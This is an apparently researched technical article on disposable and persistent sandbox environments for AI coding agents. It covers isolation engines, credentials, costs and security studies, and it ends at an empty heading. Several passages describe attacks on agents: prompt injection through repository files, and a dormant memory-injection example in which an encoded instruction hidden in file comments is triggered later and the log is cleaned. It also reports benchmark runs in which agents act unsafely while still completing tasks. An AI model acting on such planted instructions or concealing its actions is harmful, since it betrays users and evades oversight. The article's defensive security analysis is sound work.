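# Creating and destroying temporary environments for AI agents: trust, credentials and deletion

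## What a per-task environment is and the six stages of its life

A per-task environment is an isolated computer, real or virtual, that a service creates for an AI agent to carry out one task and destroys when the task is over. Vendors also call it a sandbox. Anthropic, GitHub, Mistral and OpenAI all run coding agents this way. GitHub's *Application card*, a public description of its Copilot agents, describes the strictest form of the idea, in which the environment is destroyed when the session ends, "ensuring that no state persists between runs". Much of the debate about these environments is about how fully this can be achieved.

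### Why an agent needs a computer, and one of its own

An AI agent is a large language model that works toward a goal by taking actions. The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing agents' state, describes a loop in which the harness gives the model its context, interprets the output, runs the tool the model chose, such as a shell command, and adds the result to the context for the next round.

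A computer gives this loop something to act on. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in six non-coding fields, with and without a plain Linux container that had a command line, a file editor and internet access. With the container, GPT-5's score rose from 87.8 to 97.9 in mathematics but fell in biomedicine. The score of a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 46.0 to 32.5 in mathematics, so the benefit varied by model and field. How the successful models used the container matters more for security than their scores. In a chemistry task, one of them installed a Java runtime and downloaded a library for converting compound names into structures, on its own initiative. An agent that is useful in this way runs unreviewed code from sources that nobody chose in advance.

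Two tasks on one such machine can therefore interfere with each other. The later task may read the earlier one's files or run a program that the earlier one left behind. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) traces this problem to timesharing machines, where several programs shared one computer, and describes the remedy of that era, the process, which gives each program its own memory and network ports. Environments that are supposed to be separate can also leak into each other. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a probe in which researchers started a small service in one evaluation environment and read it from another. A different benchmark in the same study built independent data for each trial, so the leak comes from particular set-ups, not from evaluation environments in general.

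A separate computer isolates a task's files and processes, but not what the model has read. In the agents that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* examines, successive tools share one context, so the output of one can influence the next. A separate computer also does not contain the changes an agent makes in outside accounts. *Planarian* counts state in external network services as part of what an agent's work changes, and destroying the computer does not undo those changes.

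### The parts

A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host. According to *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025), Linux isolates containers with namespaces, which limit what a process can see, and cgroups, which limit the resources it can use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes containers as the most common way to isolate an agent's code, with a fresh one started from a known image for each run. Their weakness, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026), is that a single flaw in the host's kernel affects every container running on it. A program called gVisor reduces this risk by placing a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel, but code runs somewhat more slowly.

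A microVM is a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel, so an attacker inside it must also break the hardware-backed boundary around the machine. Firecracker, which several agent services use to build their microVMs, boots one in the low hundreds of milliseconds. *Tracekit Box* gives that speed as a reason for choosing Firecracker, because it provides strong isolation and still starts machines quickly enough for every job to have its own.

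An ordinary virtual machine protects the host from the guest but does little to protect the guest from the host. A confidential virtual machine encrypts its memory so that the host cannot read it. *ClawLess* (2026) notes that with containers of this type, users do not have to trust the virtual machine manager. The protection depends on processor features, and *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) lists AMD's SEV, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA.

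A snapshot is a saved copy of an environment's disk, and sometimes its memory, from which a service can restore the environment or make copies. This avoids repeating set-up work, but every copy contains whatever was in the original. A saved set-up may also pass from one person to another. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* says that, for business customers, all users with access to an environment share a cache.

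A credential is a secret or signed token that gives access to a service, and any program that finds it can use it. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* warns that any command the agent runs can read the session's environment variables, where keys are often stored. A credential broker avoids this by running outside the environment and adding the real credential to permitted requests as they leave.

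The control plane is the software outside the environment that creates, tracks and stops it. When an application requests a session from OpenAI's hosted service for developers, the immediate response means only that set-up has begun. The control plane then lists the environment as provisioning, connected or failed.

### The six stages

Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, set out a life cycle for such environments as part of a larger security architecture. They propose it for high-risk tasks, and their main worry is malicious instructions that lie dormant in an agent's memory from one task to the next. Their sequence has six stages, shown here with what enters and leaves each:

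| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Environment request | The task and its needs: code, software, network, time | A request with a known sender |
| Trust assessment | The agent's current trust score; the task's requirements | A decision on what the agent may have |
| Provisioning | That decision; a base image, files and packages | A running environment with only the necessary resources |
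| Credential issuance | The agent's identity and its permitted actions | A signed credential that expires |
| Task execution | The environment, the credential and the task | Changed files, calls to outside services, a result |
| Destruction | A signal that the task has ended, or a timeout | Free capacity on the host, and whatever left the environment earlier |

This scheme differs from most current products in two ways. First, the agent itself makes the request, whereas usually a person or an application does. Second, the credential authorises the agent to use the environment. The agent needs another credential to access a code repository or a database, and that credential is usually more valuable to a thief.

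### One repair, from request to destruction

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a private code repository. The agent must read the code, install the packages the tests need, and push a branch with the fix. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar job as its introductory example. The job is very routine, but it combines the three ingredients of what the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. *Sandlock* (2026) adopts the trifecta in its threat model.

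The request specifies the repository, the starting branch and the task. The risks at this stage are that an unauthorized person sends the request, or that an authorized person's request includes text someone else wrote. GitHub lets only people with write access to a repository start its agent, hides comments by anyone else from the agent, and filters out hidden text such as HTML comments. These filters do not remove instructions written visibly in a repository file.

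Under the scheme of Huang and colleagues, the control plane would next compare the agent's trust score with the access the repair requires: private code, a package registry and the right to push. It could approve all of that access, approve part of it, or refuse. An error could admit a compromised agent or leave a sound one unable to do the job. Even a correct assessment describes the agent before it has opened any of the repository's files. GitHub's write-access rule checks the person making the request, which is easier but does not assess the agent.

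Provisioning creates the machine. Anthropic starts a fresh virtual machine with the repository already cloned and common development tools installed. The awkward part is deciding whether to install packages before the agent starts or while it works. GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* describes a set-up file that installs them in advance. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases in a Codex cloud session. The set-up phase has network access and any configured secrets. The service then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default. Mistral's *Sandbox environment* describes a sandbox where the agent installs missing tools during the session, over an open outbound connection.

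That last approach can save storage. Cheng and colleagues put the storage needed for task-specific images at up to 6 terabytes for thousands of tasks, against about 1.1 gigabytes for one shared image to which the model adds what it needs. A malicious package remains a risk with either timing. In the Codex arrangement, its installation script would run during set-up, when it could reach both the network and the secrets. In Mistral's, it would run alongside the agent's own credentials.

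For the repair, credential issuance means giving the agent the right to read one repository and push to it. The usual faults are that the token's scope is too broad, that it lasts too long, or that any program in the environment can copy it. Anthropic gives the machine a restricted stand-in credential. A proxy outside the machine verifies this credential, swaps it for the real GitHub token, and allows pushes only to the session's current branch. Mistral places a GitHub access token inside the environment and advises customers not to expose production secrets there.

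The agent now runs the test, reads the error, edits a file, runs the test again and pushes the branch. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* gives a hard limit of 59 minutes for this stage. If a sentence in the repository has misled the agent, it may now use commands that the environment permits to send the code to a stranger or push a sabotaged fix. Network rules limit where it can send the code. By default, Anthropic lets a session reach package registries, GitHub and other listed domains. A customer can switch the network off, but the agent must still reach the model, and Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* says that data may leave through that connection.

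Destruction begins when the session ends, when somebody deletes it, or when it has sat idle too long. OpenAI's hosted service may delete an environment once activity and its automatic keep-alive signals have stopped for an hour. A deletion request can fail while set-up or execution is finishing, and the application must then retry. Anthropic reclaims an idle machine but keeps the conversation, so a developer who reopens the session gets that history back on a fresh machine, without the shell commands that were still running. In every case the branch survives, because producing it was the purpose of the job, and any sabotaged fix in it survives too. Destruction can also leave unwanted remnants, such as a credential that still works, a process in another service, or old data on an unsanitized disk.

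### Who may cause harm

Five parties could turn this repair into an incident.

An agent can do damage without running hostile code if the text it reads misleads it. *Sandlock* describes how instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output can take over the agent's model, a technique known as prompt injection. Strongly isolating the machine does little to prevent this damage, because the agent does it with the access the task gave it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for agents on the Kubernetes container platform, concludes that operators should treat the agent itself as an untrusted tenant.

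Another customer on the same hardware can attack by escaping their own environment and entering a neighbouring one. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) includes isolation failure and leakage between tenants in its threat model. The choice between a container and a microVM matters most for this kind of attack.

Once the agent or the set-up script installs a malicious package, the package runs inside the environment and can use whatever files, network access and credentials are available there.

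The careless operator means no harm but may enable all the others. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that both systems tested let agents run arbitrary code with excessive privileges, unrestricted file access and open outbound connections. Smaller mistakes matter too, such as putting keys into images, source code or logs, which OpenAI's *Sandbox security* tells developers not to do.

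The last threat comes from the host. Anyone who controls the physical machine, or breaks into its management software, can ordinarily read the memory of every guest on it, including the private repository. Confidential virtual machines are designed to protect against this threat. They don't protect against a misled agent, because its instructions arrive through legitimate channels and the processor can't distinguish its actions from legitimate ones.

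### Where the views part

Developers and researchers disagree about which stage matters most for safety. Some would give every task a new environment, so that nothing an attacker plants remains for the next task. Others would reuse environments, because rebuilding takes time and discards installed software and unfinished work. A third group would assess trust before provisioning, using evidence such as a trust score or a hardware-signed attestation of the agent's software to decide how much the agent receives. A fourth group holds that any environment may be compromised, so credentials should be kept outside it. An operator can combine these approaches, as Huang and colleagues do. The disagreement is over four factual questions: whether a trust assessment still holds by the time the agent acts, whether a reset environment is as clean as a new one, whether stopping an environment also ends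 its access to other services, and what counts as deletion.

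## The case for a new environment for every task

Destroying the environment after every task removes all the changes made inside it, so the operator does not have to find the harmful ones. An agent that installs packages and runs their code may leave behind an altered start-up file, a background process or malicious files in a package cache. Cleaning the environment would require finding each of these changes, and an attacker will choose ones that are hard to find.

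Using a new environment for every task also stops an attacker from building on an earlier success. On a long-lived machine, an attacker who gets in during a trivial job on Monday can wait there for a job with valuable data on Thursday. If Thursday's job has its own machine, the attacker has to get in again, using only what that job reads. Nobody has to judge whether an agent has been compromised, because every agent is treated the same way.

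A new environment also gives each run a known starting point. Environments start from an image, a saved set of files, so inspecting an image shows the starting state of every run that uses it. When a run goes wrong, a developer can start another from the same image and try to reproduce the fault. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes the same argument to sell microVMs to makers of security scanners, who routinely run suspect code. It promises them "no residual state between scans".

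### One environment per run in agent testing

Researchers who test agents follow the rule strictly, mostly for measurement. *SECLAW* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that generates security tasks for agents and runs each one in its own container. Before a run, the framework builds a workspace from a configuration that lists the input files, software, permissions and tools. The agent can reach only those resources. Afterwards the framework records the final state of the workspace and every tool call, then destroys the container.

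SeClaw's attack success score is the number of attempts that reached an unsafe result, divided by all attempts. If an agent could find a file left over from an earlier attempt, the attempts would no longer be separate trials, and two models with the same score might have faced different tests. Song and colleagues have not yet published results for any model, so for now SeClaw is evidence of how testers think a fair trial should work.

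*AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) shows that a new container does little to prevent unsafe behavior during the task itself. The study combined four agent harnesses with five models and ran each of the 20 combinations once on each of 328 tasks. Every task contained a planted attack, for example in an uploaded file, a web page or a tool, and every run had a new container with its own workspace and session. Of the 6,560 runs, 4,461 (68.0%) triggered at least one predefined unsafe signal, though a prohibited attempt could count even if it achieved nothing. In 4,344 runs the agent did something unsafe and also finished the job, so a user who checked only the finished work would have seen nothing wrong.

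No run in AgentS4D reused a container, so the study can't show whether reuse would have made things worse. Its containers also kept their access to the public internet, though the secrets and the attack targets were synthetic or under the researchers' control. The study does show that an attack that arrives with the task can operate for the whole task, because the container is destroyed only afterwards.

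### From request to first command

How often an operator can practically create a new environment depends on how long each one takes to create. In June 2026 AWS (2026) launched Lambda MicroVMs, a service that runs each user's or job's code in a Firecracker microVM. Most of the setup happens before anyone requests a machine. According to AWS, the service starts a microVM from a standard base image, follows the customer's build instructions, starts the customer's application and, if configured to, waits for the application to signal that it is ready. It then saves the disk and memory, including all running processes, as a snapshot.

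A request then goes through these steps:

1. An application asks the control plane for a microVM and names the image. The machine's status is now "pending".
2. The control plane places the machine, which means choosing a physical host with enough free memory and processor time, and reserves that capacity.
3. The host prepares the disk. It can combine a read-only image, shared by many machines, with a private layer for whatever this machine writes. Lambda restores the disk from the snapshot.
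4. The control plane attaches the network rules. Lambda has separate rules for incoming and outgoing traffic, and the rules during the build can differ from those at run time. A customer could therefore let the build download packages and deny the finished machine that access.
5. The machine boots its kernel and starts its programs. A machine restored from a snapshot skips this step, because its memory already holds a running system.
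6. A start-up routine written by the customer runs inside the machine. If it succeeds, the status changes to "running" and the machine accepts its first command through its own web address. If it fails, Lambda may terminate the machine without ever putting it to use.

A machine made this way is still a copy, and AWS warns that all copies share any secret or identifier that the application created during the build. Customers should create those in the start-up routine instead.

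Published start times differ by a factor of thousands because they measure different things. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) reports that a bare Firecracker boot takes a median of about 110 to 200 milliseconds, and that the slowest 1% take more than 300. It also reports that building a realistic agent environment from scratch, with a repository and its dependencies, takes tens of seconds, while restoring the virtual machine from a memory snapshot takes less than ten milliseconds. AWS describes the start of Lambda MicroVMs only as "near-instant", though it quotes a customer at Siemens whose coding sandboxes start "in seconds". Unikraft, a competing cloud company, advertises about 10 milliseconds for a complete agent environment.

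None of these delays matters much in a twenty-minute repair to a code repository, but they do for an agent that opens a new environment for every tool call, because it waits dozens of times in a session.

### How Kubernetes and AWS assign environments

The container platform Kubernetes has a project for this purpose called Agent Sandbox. A Kubernetes user submits a description of what should exist, and a program called a controller creates it and keeps it in that state. Kubernetes runs containers in pods, each of which is one container or a small group of containers that run together on one host. According to Kubernetes (2026), starting a new pod adds about a second of delay.

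Agent Sandbox's *Overview* describes how a request leads to an environment. An administrator writes a template with the image, storage and network rules. A warm pool keeps some sandboxes from that template running in advance. An application submits a claim that names the pool, and the controller assigns it one of the waiting sandboxes. Each sandbox has one pod, which runs on gVisor or on Kata Containers, and Kata Containers puts the pod in a small virtual machine.

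Agent Sandbox does not provide isolation itself and accepts ordinary containers, so a carelessly written template produces a sandbox that shares the host's kernel. Administrators can guard against this with a rule that checks each sandbox request. In Agent Sandbox's example, Kubernetes rejects any sandbox whose description does not specify gVisor.

Some of Agent Sandbox's defaults are strict. *Runtime API*, its reference for the current version, states that pods made from a template receive no Kubernetes credential unless the template specifies one. An empty list of outgoing network rules blocks all outgoing traffic. The hardened template in *Warm Pool Quickstart* permits only domain-name lookups.

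If a claim adds its own environment variables or storage, no waiting sandbox fits it, and the controller has to start one from the template. The more a request is customized for its task, the less likely it is to get a ready sandbox from the pool. Agent Sandbox's *Documentation* says the pool assigns a sandbox "in milliseconds". Agent Sandbox's *Performance Assessment* sets looser default pass thresholds for the project's main load test, of one second for the median claim and five seconds for the 99th percentile, measured from the claim's arrival until the sandbox is ready.

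The project's designers had long-running agents in mind, so its environments are not disposable by default. A sandbox without a shutdown time never expires. If a sandbox is created directly with a shutdown time, the controller deletes the pod at that time but keeps the sandbox's record and storage volumes, unless the operator has chosen to delete them. An operator who wants one environment per task has to set both a shutdown time and the deletion option.

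A correctly built environment can still go to the wrong person. AgentCore Runtime, AWS's hosting service for agents, runs each session in its own microVM, then terminates the microVM and sanitizes its memory when the session ends. But AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* states that the service does not enforce which user belongs to which session, so the customer's own software must keep track. If that software attaches one user's session ID to another user's request, the second user gets access to the first user's live environment, including its files, even though the isolation between microVMs is working correctly.

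### Instructions that wait in memory

The dormant instructions that most worry Huang and colleagues are an attack they call logic-layer prompt control injection. Ordinary prompt injection is meant to redirect an agent immediately, whereas this attack stays in the agent's long-term memory until a later event triggers it.

The worked example involves an agent that manages calendars. The attacker notices that the agent schedules meetings automatically for senior staff, and uploads a file whose comments hide an encoded instruction to always schedule meetings for a certain John Doe without confirmation. The agent stores this instruction under a label that makes it look like an internal priority rule, in a vector database, which finds entries by similarity of meaning. The agent then behaves normally for days, over several user sessions, until somebody writes that John Doe needs a meeting. The database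 returns the stored note as relevant, and the agent books the meeting without checking. In the last step, the attack removes the note and cleans the log.

Huang and colleagues name temporary environments as the main defence against this kind of persistence and checks on the integrity of memory as the second. They rate the remaining risk as "low" but give no test results for that rating. They describe a testing tool whose target is that a planted instruction should survive no more than one session, but they don't report whether the target was met.

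Their own example is hard to reconcile with the rating. The note sits in a vector database that several sessions share, and the database would be of little use to the agent if they didn't. Destroying the environment in which the agent read the file does not change that database. The next environment starts clean, connects to the database, and receives the note when the trigger phrase appears.

The proposal does call for destroying the environment "and all associated data", which could include the memory. Deleting the memory would make the defence work, but the agent would forget everything it had learned after each task, including what its users wanted it to remember. If the operator keeps the memory, the risk remains. The proposal's integrity checks help only partly, because they confirm that a record is authentic and unaltered, and a malicious note that the agent wrote down in good faith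 would pass. The proposal also includes a more promising defence, which is to record where each memory came from so that an instruction found in the comments of an uploaded file doesn't have the force of company policy. That defence works equally well in a reused environment.

One of the six sources of attack that AgentS4D tests is memory loaded into the fresh container before the task begins.

Shared files can carry an attack from one environment to the next in the same way. Docker runs agents in microVMs on a developer's own computer, and by default the agent edits the developer's working folder directly. If the agent plants something there, the change remains after the microVM is deleted, and the next microVM opens the same folder. Docker also lets the agent work on a private copy, with read-only access to the original.

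### What the bound on attack success covers

Huang and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee. Let ε be the probability that an attack succeeds when there are no defences, and let $d_i$ be the probability that defence layer *i* detects it. With *k* layers,

$$P(\text{success}) \le \varepsilon \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1 - d_i)$$

The proof adds one layer at a time. An attack that has evaded the earlier layers evades the next with probability one minus that layer's detection rate. This holds only if the layers are independent, meaning that evading one makes it no easier to evade another.

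Suppose an undefended attack succeeds half the time and three layers each detect 80% of attacks. If the layers are independent, the probability that an attack succeeds is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004, or one in 250. If every attack that gets past one layer gets past all three, the second and third layers add nothing, and the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or one in ten. That is 25 times higher, although each layer's detection rate is the same. Layers that share only some of their weaknesses would fall in between.

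The layers of this architecture probably share weaknesses, because the design lets all of them draw on the agent's current trust score. Access rules can require a minimum score, and the runtime loosens its restrictions as the score rises. An attack that leaves the score high, such as a dormant instruction, therefore weakens several defences at once.

The bound also doesn't account for destroying an environment. Every factor in it is a probability of detection, whereas destruction is useful because it works on things nobody has detected. So the formula can't support the claim that temporary environments make persistence unlikely, even if the layers are independent.

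Another formula in the same paper is more useful here. It calculates the chance of a successful attack by multiplying five probabilities: that the attacker plants the instruction, that it survives clean-up, that the trigger occurs, that the instruction then runs, and that it escapes detection. Destroying an environment can reduce the second probability, but the value of doing so depends almost entirely on where the attack is stored. A malicious program on the environment's own disk has no chance of surviving complete destruction, so the whole product is zero for every later task, whatever the other four probabilities are. If the attack is a note in an outside database, destroying the environment doesn't change its chance of survival.

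### The engine that outlives the environment

An attacker who breaks out of an environment reaches the host, which remains after the task ends. The protection a disposable environment gives therefore depends on the engine, the software that separates the environment from the host. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined the engines of five sandbox products on one physical server, using each product's default settings.

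They made six measurements. They counted how many of 14 kernel features used in past attacks a program inside the sandbox could reach, and how many of 28 probes revealed details of the host. They checked how many of seven standard Linux hardening layers an operator could add. They also reviewed two years of published flaws, how quickly fixes reached users, and whether each engine's developers fuzz it, meaning they feed it vast numbers of malformed inputs to find bugs.

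| Product | Engine | Attack features reachable (of 14) | Host details leaked (of 28) | Hardening layers an operator cannot add (of 7) | Engine flaws published in two years | Engine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2b | Firecracker (microVM) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted |
| microsandbox | libkrun (microVM) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Current |
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor (microVM) | 12 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Unchanged for over 471 days |
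| gVisor | gVisor (second kernel) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Current |
| Daytona | runc (container) | 11 | 10 | 5 | 4 | Current |

The paper concludes that the three types of engine differ clearly on every architectural measurement, and the information they leaked about the host supports this. MicroVMs revealed almost nothing, gVisor revealed the host's total memory and model name, and the container-based product revealed ten details, including the serial numbers of the host's disks. All four of runc's published flaws could let an attacker escape to the host, and none of gVisor's could.

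The count of reachable features fits the conclusion less well. Daytona, the container product, scored the same as one microVM product and slightly better than another. Being able to reach a feature is not the same as escaping, and a microVM puts another barrier behind the feature. But the three microVM products range from 7 to 12, so a buyer can't infer much about this count just from knowing that a product uses microVMs. e2b did well partly because Firecracker is restricted to 55 kinds of request to the host's kernel.

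No flaws have been published for libkrun, probably because few people have looked for them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no fuzzing of libkrun by its developers, and they leave the zero out of their ranking. Firecracker had no published escape flaws either, until two appeared in 2026. One of them let an attacker overwrite files on the host, and destroying guests would not undo such a change.

The widest differences were in how long products take to adopt security fixes for the engines they are built on, and these had nothing to do with the type of engine. When researchers report a flaw privately, the developers of Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor publish the fix on the day they announce the flaw, and runc's developers have nearly always done so. gVisor users on the regular release channel get fixes at once. The makers of arrakis pinned their version of Cloud Hypervisor in February 2025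 and had not changed it more than 471 days later, after 12 further releases. The two serious fixes that arrakis lacked had been available for at least 90 days and at least 7 days, so the 471 days don't measure how long a known hole stood open. The default version for people who host e2b themselves had lacked a fix for a possible escape for at least 44 days, and outsiders can't tell which version e2b's own cloud service runs.

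Daytona, which has the weakest kind of isolation of the five products, was up to date, while arrakis, which has a strong kind, was not. The study assumes a single operator running untrusted code on its own hardware and excludes attacks by one customer on another, so its results don't show which product is safest in a shared cloud. For an operator who relies on disposability, the patch delays are the most worrying finding, because every new environment starts with the same known flaws. On the default settings that the study examined, an operator creating ten thousand arrakis environments a day would have run them all on the engine of February 2025, and an escape from any one of them would have reached a host that went on to serve others.

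## The case for keeping environments between tasks

An agent's work often lasts longer than one session. A developer may ask for a fix one day and request changes to it the next. If the operator destroys the environment after each session, the agent has to clone the repository and install its packages again before it can continue. People who favour keeping environments see this as a waste of time and money, since most of the rebuilt files are the same as before.

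GitHub Copilot agents waited for their users about 80% of the time in a typical session with several prompts, according to a study by Banruo Liu and colleagues cited in *Agents are sessions, not requests* (Williams and Nardini, 2026). Each prompt led to an average of 396 seconds of work. Williams and Nardini assume two prompts an hour, which means an agent works for 22% of an eight-hour day. An operator who destroyed the environment during every wait would have to rebuild it 16 times a day, and preparing a large repository from scratch takes minutes, according to tianpan.co.

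Agents also need to return to earlier states. An agent that tries several fixes for one bug needs to go back to the state before the first attempt, or to a promising point halfway through. A new environment provides only the starting image.

### Four ways to keep an environment

| Form | How it works | What survives a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Warm pool | The service starts environments in advance and gives one to each task | Nothing from the task, unless the operator returns used environments to the pool |
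| Pause and resume | The service takes a snapshot, frees the machine and restores the snapshot later | Files, and running programs if the snapshot includes memory |
| Persistent disk | The service attaches the same storage to a new machine each time | Files on that storage |
| Long-lived machine | The machine stays on between tasks | Everything while it runs, but often only the disks once it stops |

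A warm pool holds environments that are set up in advance but contain no work from earlier tasks. Google Cloud advertises start times below a second for pools in its version of Agent Sandbox, up to 90% better than cold starts. Choosing the pool's size and contents is difficult. If the pool is too small, a burst of requests falls back on slow starts, and if it is too large, the operator pays for idle memory. In an example from tianpan.co, a generic image saves 200 milliseconds of booting but not the 40 seconds of package installation that follow. To be useful, the pool therefore needs environments built for particular repositories, which the operator must replace whenever a repository's list of packages changes. An environment from the pool is as safe as any other new one if the operator destroys it after one task. If it goes back into the pool, its safety depends on how well the operator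 can clean it.

Pausing a sandbox between tasks and resuming it later keeps the agent's work. Williams and Nardini describe Agent Substrate, an open-source system from Google that separates an agent's sandbox from the machine running it. When the agent goes idle, the application calls Agent Substrate to save the sandbox to storage and free the machine. When the next request arrives, Agent Substrate restores the sandbox on any free machine.

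Running programs survive only if the snapshot includes them. AX, a layer that Google built on Agent Substrate, currently saves only files, so the agent's programs have to start again and a half-finished test run would be lost.

Williams and Nardini estimate that 100 coding agents, each with its own permanently reserved share of a machine, cost about $1,288 a month. If the application pauses each agent after two idle minutes, an agent occupies a machine for 29% of the day, and they estimate this could save up to 40%. The application has to request the pause because Agent Substrate does not suspend idle agents on its own. When idle agents occupy every machine, a request for another agent waits up to five seconds by default and then fails.

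Keeping a machine running avoids the need to pause and restore it. Pei and Robertson (2026) present Google's case for this using personal agents such as OpenClaw, which serve one user and are designed to run continuously as a single copy. Google's Cloud Run instances, launched in August 2026, can run for up to seven days at a time. An instance with one virtual processor and one gibibyte of memory costs $5.70 for 30 days, according to DataCenterNews Asia Pacific. The agents in Williams and Nardini's estimate have the same nominal size and cost about $12.88 each, or nearly $8 after a 40% saving. Cloud Run is cheaper because its customers share processors, so pausing isn't the only way to save money on an agent that is mostly idle.

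### Amazon's AgentCore

By default, AgentCore Runtime terminates a session's microVM after 15 minutes without activity, or after eight hours at most, and the session's files are lost. In March 2026, AWS added a persistent disk as a preview. AWS explains in its announcement, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026), that agents write code and install packages, and that until then "that work was lost when a session stopped".

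AWS's *Persist session state across stop/resume with a filesystem configuration (Preview)* describes how a service can keep an agent's files while replacing its microVM. The first request in a session gets a microVM with an empty directory at a path the customer has chosen. While the agent works, the service copies the directory's contents to durable storage in the background. When the session stops, the service saves any remaining changes and terminates the microVM. A later request with the same session ID gets a new microVM with the directory restored. The service does not restore running programs or packages that the agent installed outside the directory. The final save happens during an orderly shutdown, so a crash could lose the latest changes.

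The limits have not changed since the preview began. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* still lists 1 GB per session, which customers cannot raise, and room for roughly 100,000 to 200,000 files. The service deletes the files after 14 days without a request or when the customer updates the agent's version, so a routine update erases every user's workspace, including anything an attacker left there. Customers who want more permanent storage can attach their own file systems. According to AWS's *File system configurations for AgentCore Runtime*, those do not expire, remain after updates, and can serve several sessions and agents at once.

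Later in 2026 AWS added long-lived machines. AWS's *Instances* describes sessions of up to 14 days on a machine in the customer's own account, optionally with graphics processors. Up to 20 agents can work on the same files in one session. After 14 days the service terminates the machine but keeps any persistent disks, and the next request with the same session ID attaches them to a new machine. Deleting the session also deletes the disks.

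InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* cites an analysis by the company eCorpIT that puts the break-even point at about 24% sustained processor use, below which microVMs are cheaper than long-lived machines. The coding agent that works 22% of the day spends part of that time waiting for the model, so it would probably be cheaper to run on a microVM. Long-lived machines make more sense for heavy jobs such as simulation and 3D rendering.

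### Google's Agent Compute Engine

In October 2026 Google announced a service that pauses idle environments. In *Agent Compute Engine deep dive*, Venkatapathy and Jnagal (2026) explain that Google built it because existing kinds of computing were not designed for hundreds of millions of agents.

According to Le Fil IA's *Google Cloud lance Agent Compute Engine* (2026), each session gets its own microVM, with its own kernel, administrator rights and a disk volume. The harness runs outside the microVM. The physical hosts keep no state of their own, and a cryptographic check protects their read-only system files. This matters for long-lived environments, because an attacker who escaped from one would find it harder to leave anything permanent on the host. Le Fil IA's *Google présente Agent Compute Engine pour exécuter des agents IA* (2026) adds that quick snapshots pause idle microVMs, and that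 agents using the same operating system share memory until one changes it. Credentials stay outside the microVM.

*Google anuncia Agent Compute Engine* (Rockweew, 2026) reports that the service is ten times more efficient, the only performance figure available. Google gave no start-up times and didn't say how many agents fit on a host, so it's unclear what the gain means in practice. *Google Cloud Plans Preview of Isolated Agent Compute Engine* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Google already runs its Gemini work agent on the service and plans to offer customers a preview, without a firm date or price.

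### Saving files and programs together

An agent searching for a solution needs many saved states, because it may try a fix, see the tests fail and go back to try something else. Going back means restoring both the files and the running program. If the agent restores only the files, the program may still hold the discarded version in memory, and if it restores only the program, the program will be working with files that have changed since. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that saves and restores both together.

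DeltaBox takes advantage of how little changes at each step. Dong and colleagues found that an average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file system. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the layer in which the agent has been writing and puts an empty layer on top. To restore them, it switches to an earlier stack of layers, without copying anything. To save the program, it makes a frozen copy of the agent's process. The copy shares memory with the original until one of them changes it. To restore the program, DeltaBox starts a new process from the frozen one, with a slower copy on disk as a backup. It saves while the agent waits for the model's next reply, so saving doesn't delay the agent.

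The experiment replayed recorded attempts at coding problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In each attempt, an agent had explored a tree of possible fixes over 30 rounds, with about 26 saves and 28 restores on average. Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with five alternatives:

| System | Mean save (ms) | Mean restore (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 | 1.86 |
| E2B, saving changes to the whole virtual machine | 1,072 | 424.7 |
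| CubeSandbox, saving changes to the whole virtual machine | 839.8 | 643.9 |
| Saved processes plus file snapshots | 567.6 | 609.5 |
| Firecracker memory snapshots plus disk snapshots | 647.9 | 2,568 |
| Copying the files and running all earlier commands again | 313.2 | 14,221 |

They then replayed 12 complete searches on three of these systems. Saving and restoring added 1–2% to the running time on DeltaBox, 64–86% on E2B and 74–104% on CubeSandbox. DeltaBox was also 10 to 25 times faster than the other two at creating up to 64 copies of one environment. Developers need such copies when they train agents on many parallel attempts. Because the searches were recordings, the results measure speed but don't show whether agents would fix more bugs.

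Part of DeltaBox's speed comes from weaker separation. E2B and CubeSandbox restore an entire virtual machine each time, while DeltaBox runs many branches of a task inside one virtual machine, where they share a kernel. That seems a reasonable trade when the branches are attempts at the same bug, but it would be a poor one if they belonged to different customers.

Restoring an environment to an earlier state can also leave some of a task's changes in place. DeltaBox does not save or restore files outside the task's repository, so a malicious program that had copied itself elsewhere on the machine would remain. Changes to outside services also remain.

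### Which environments an operator can release

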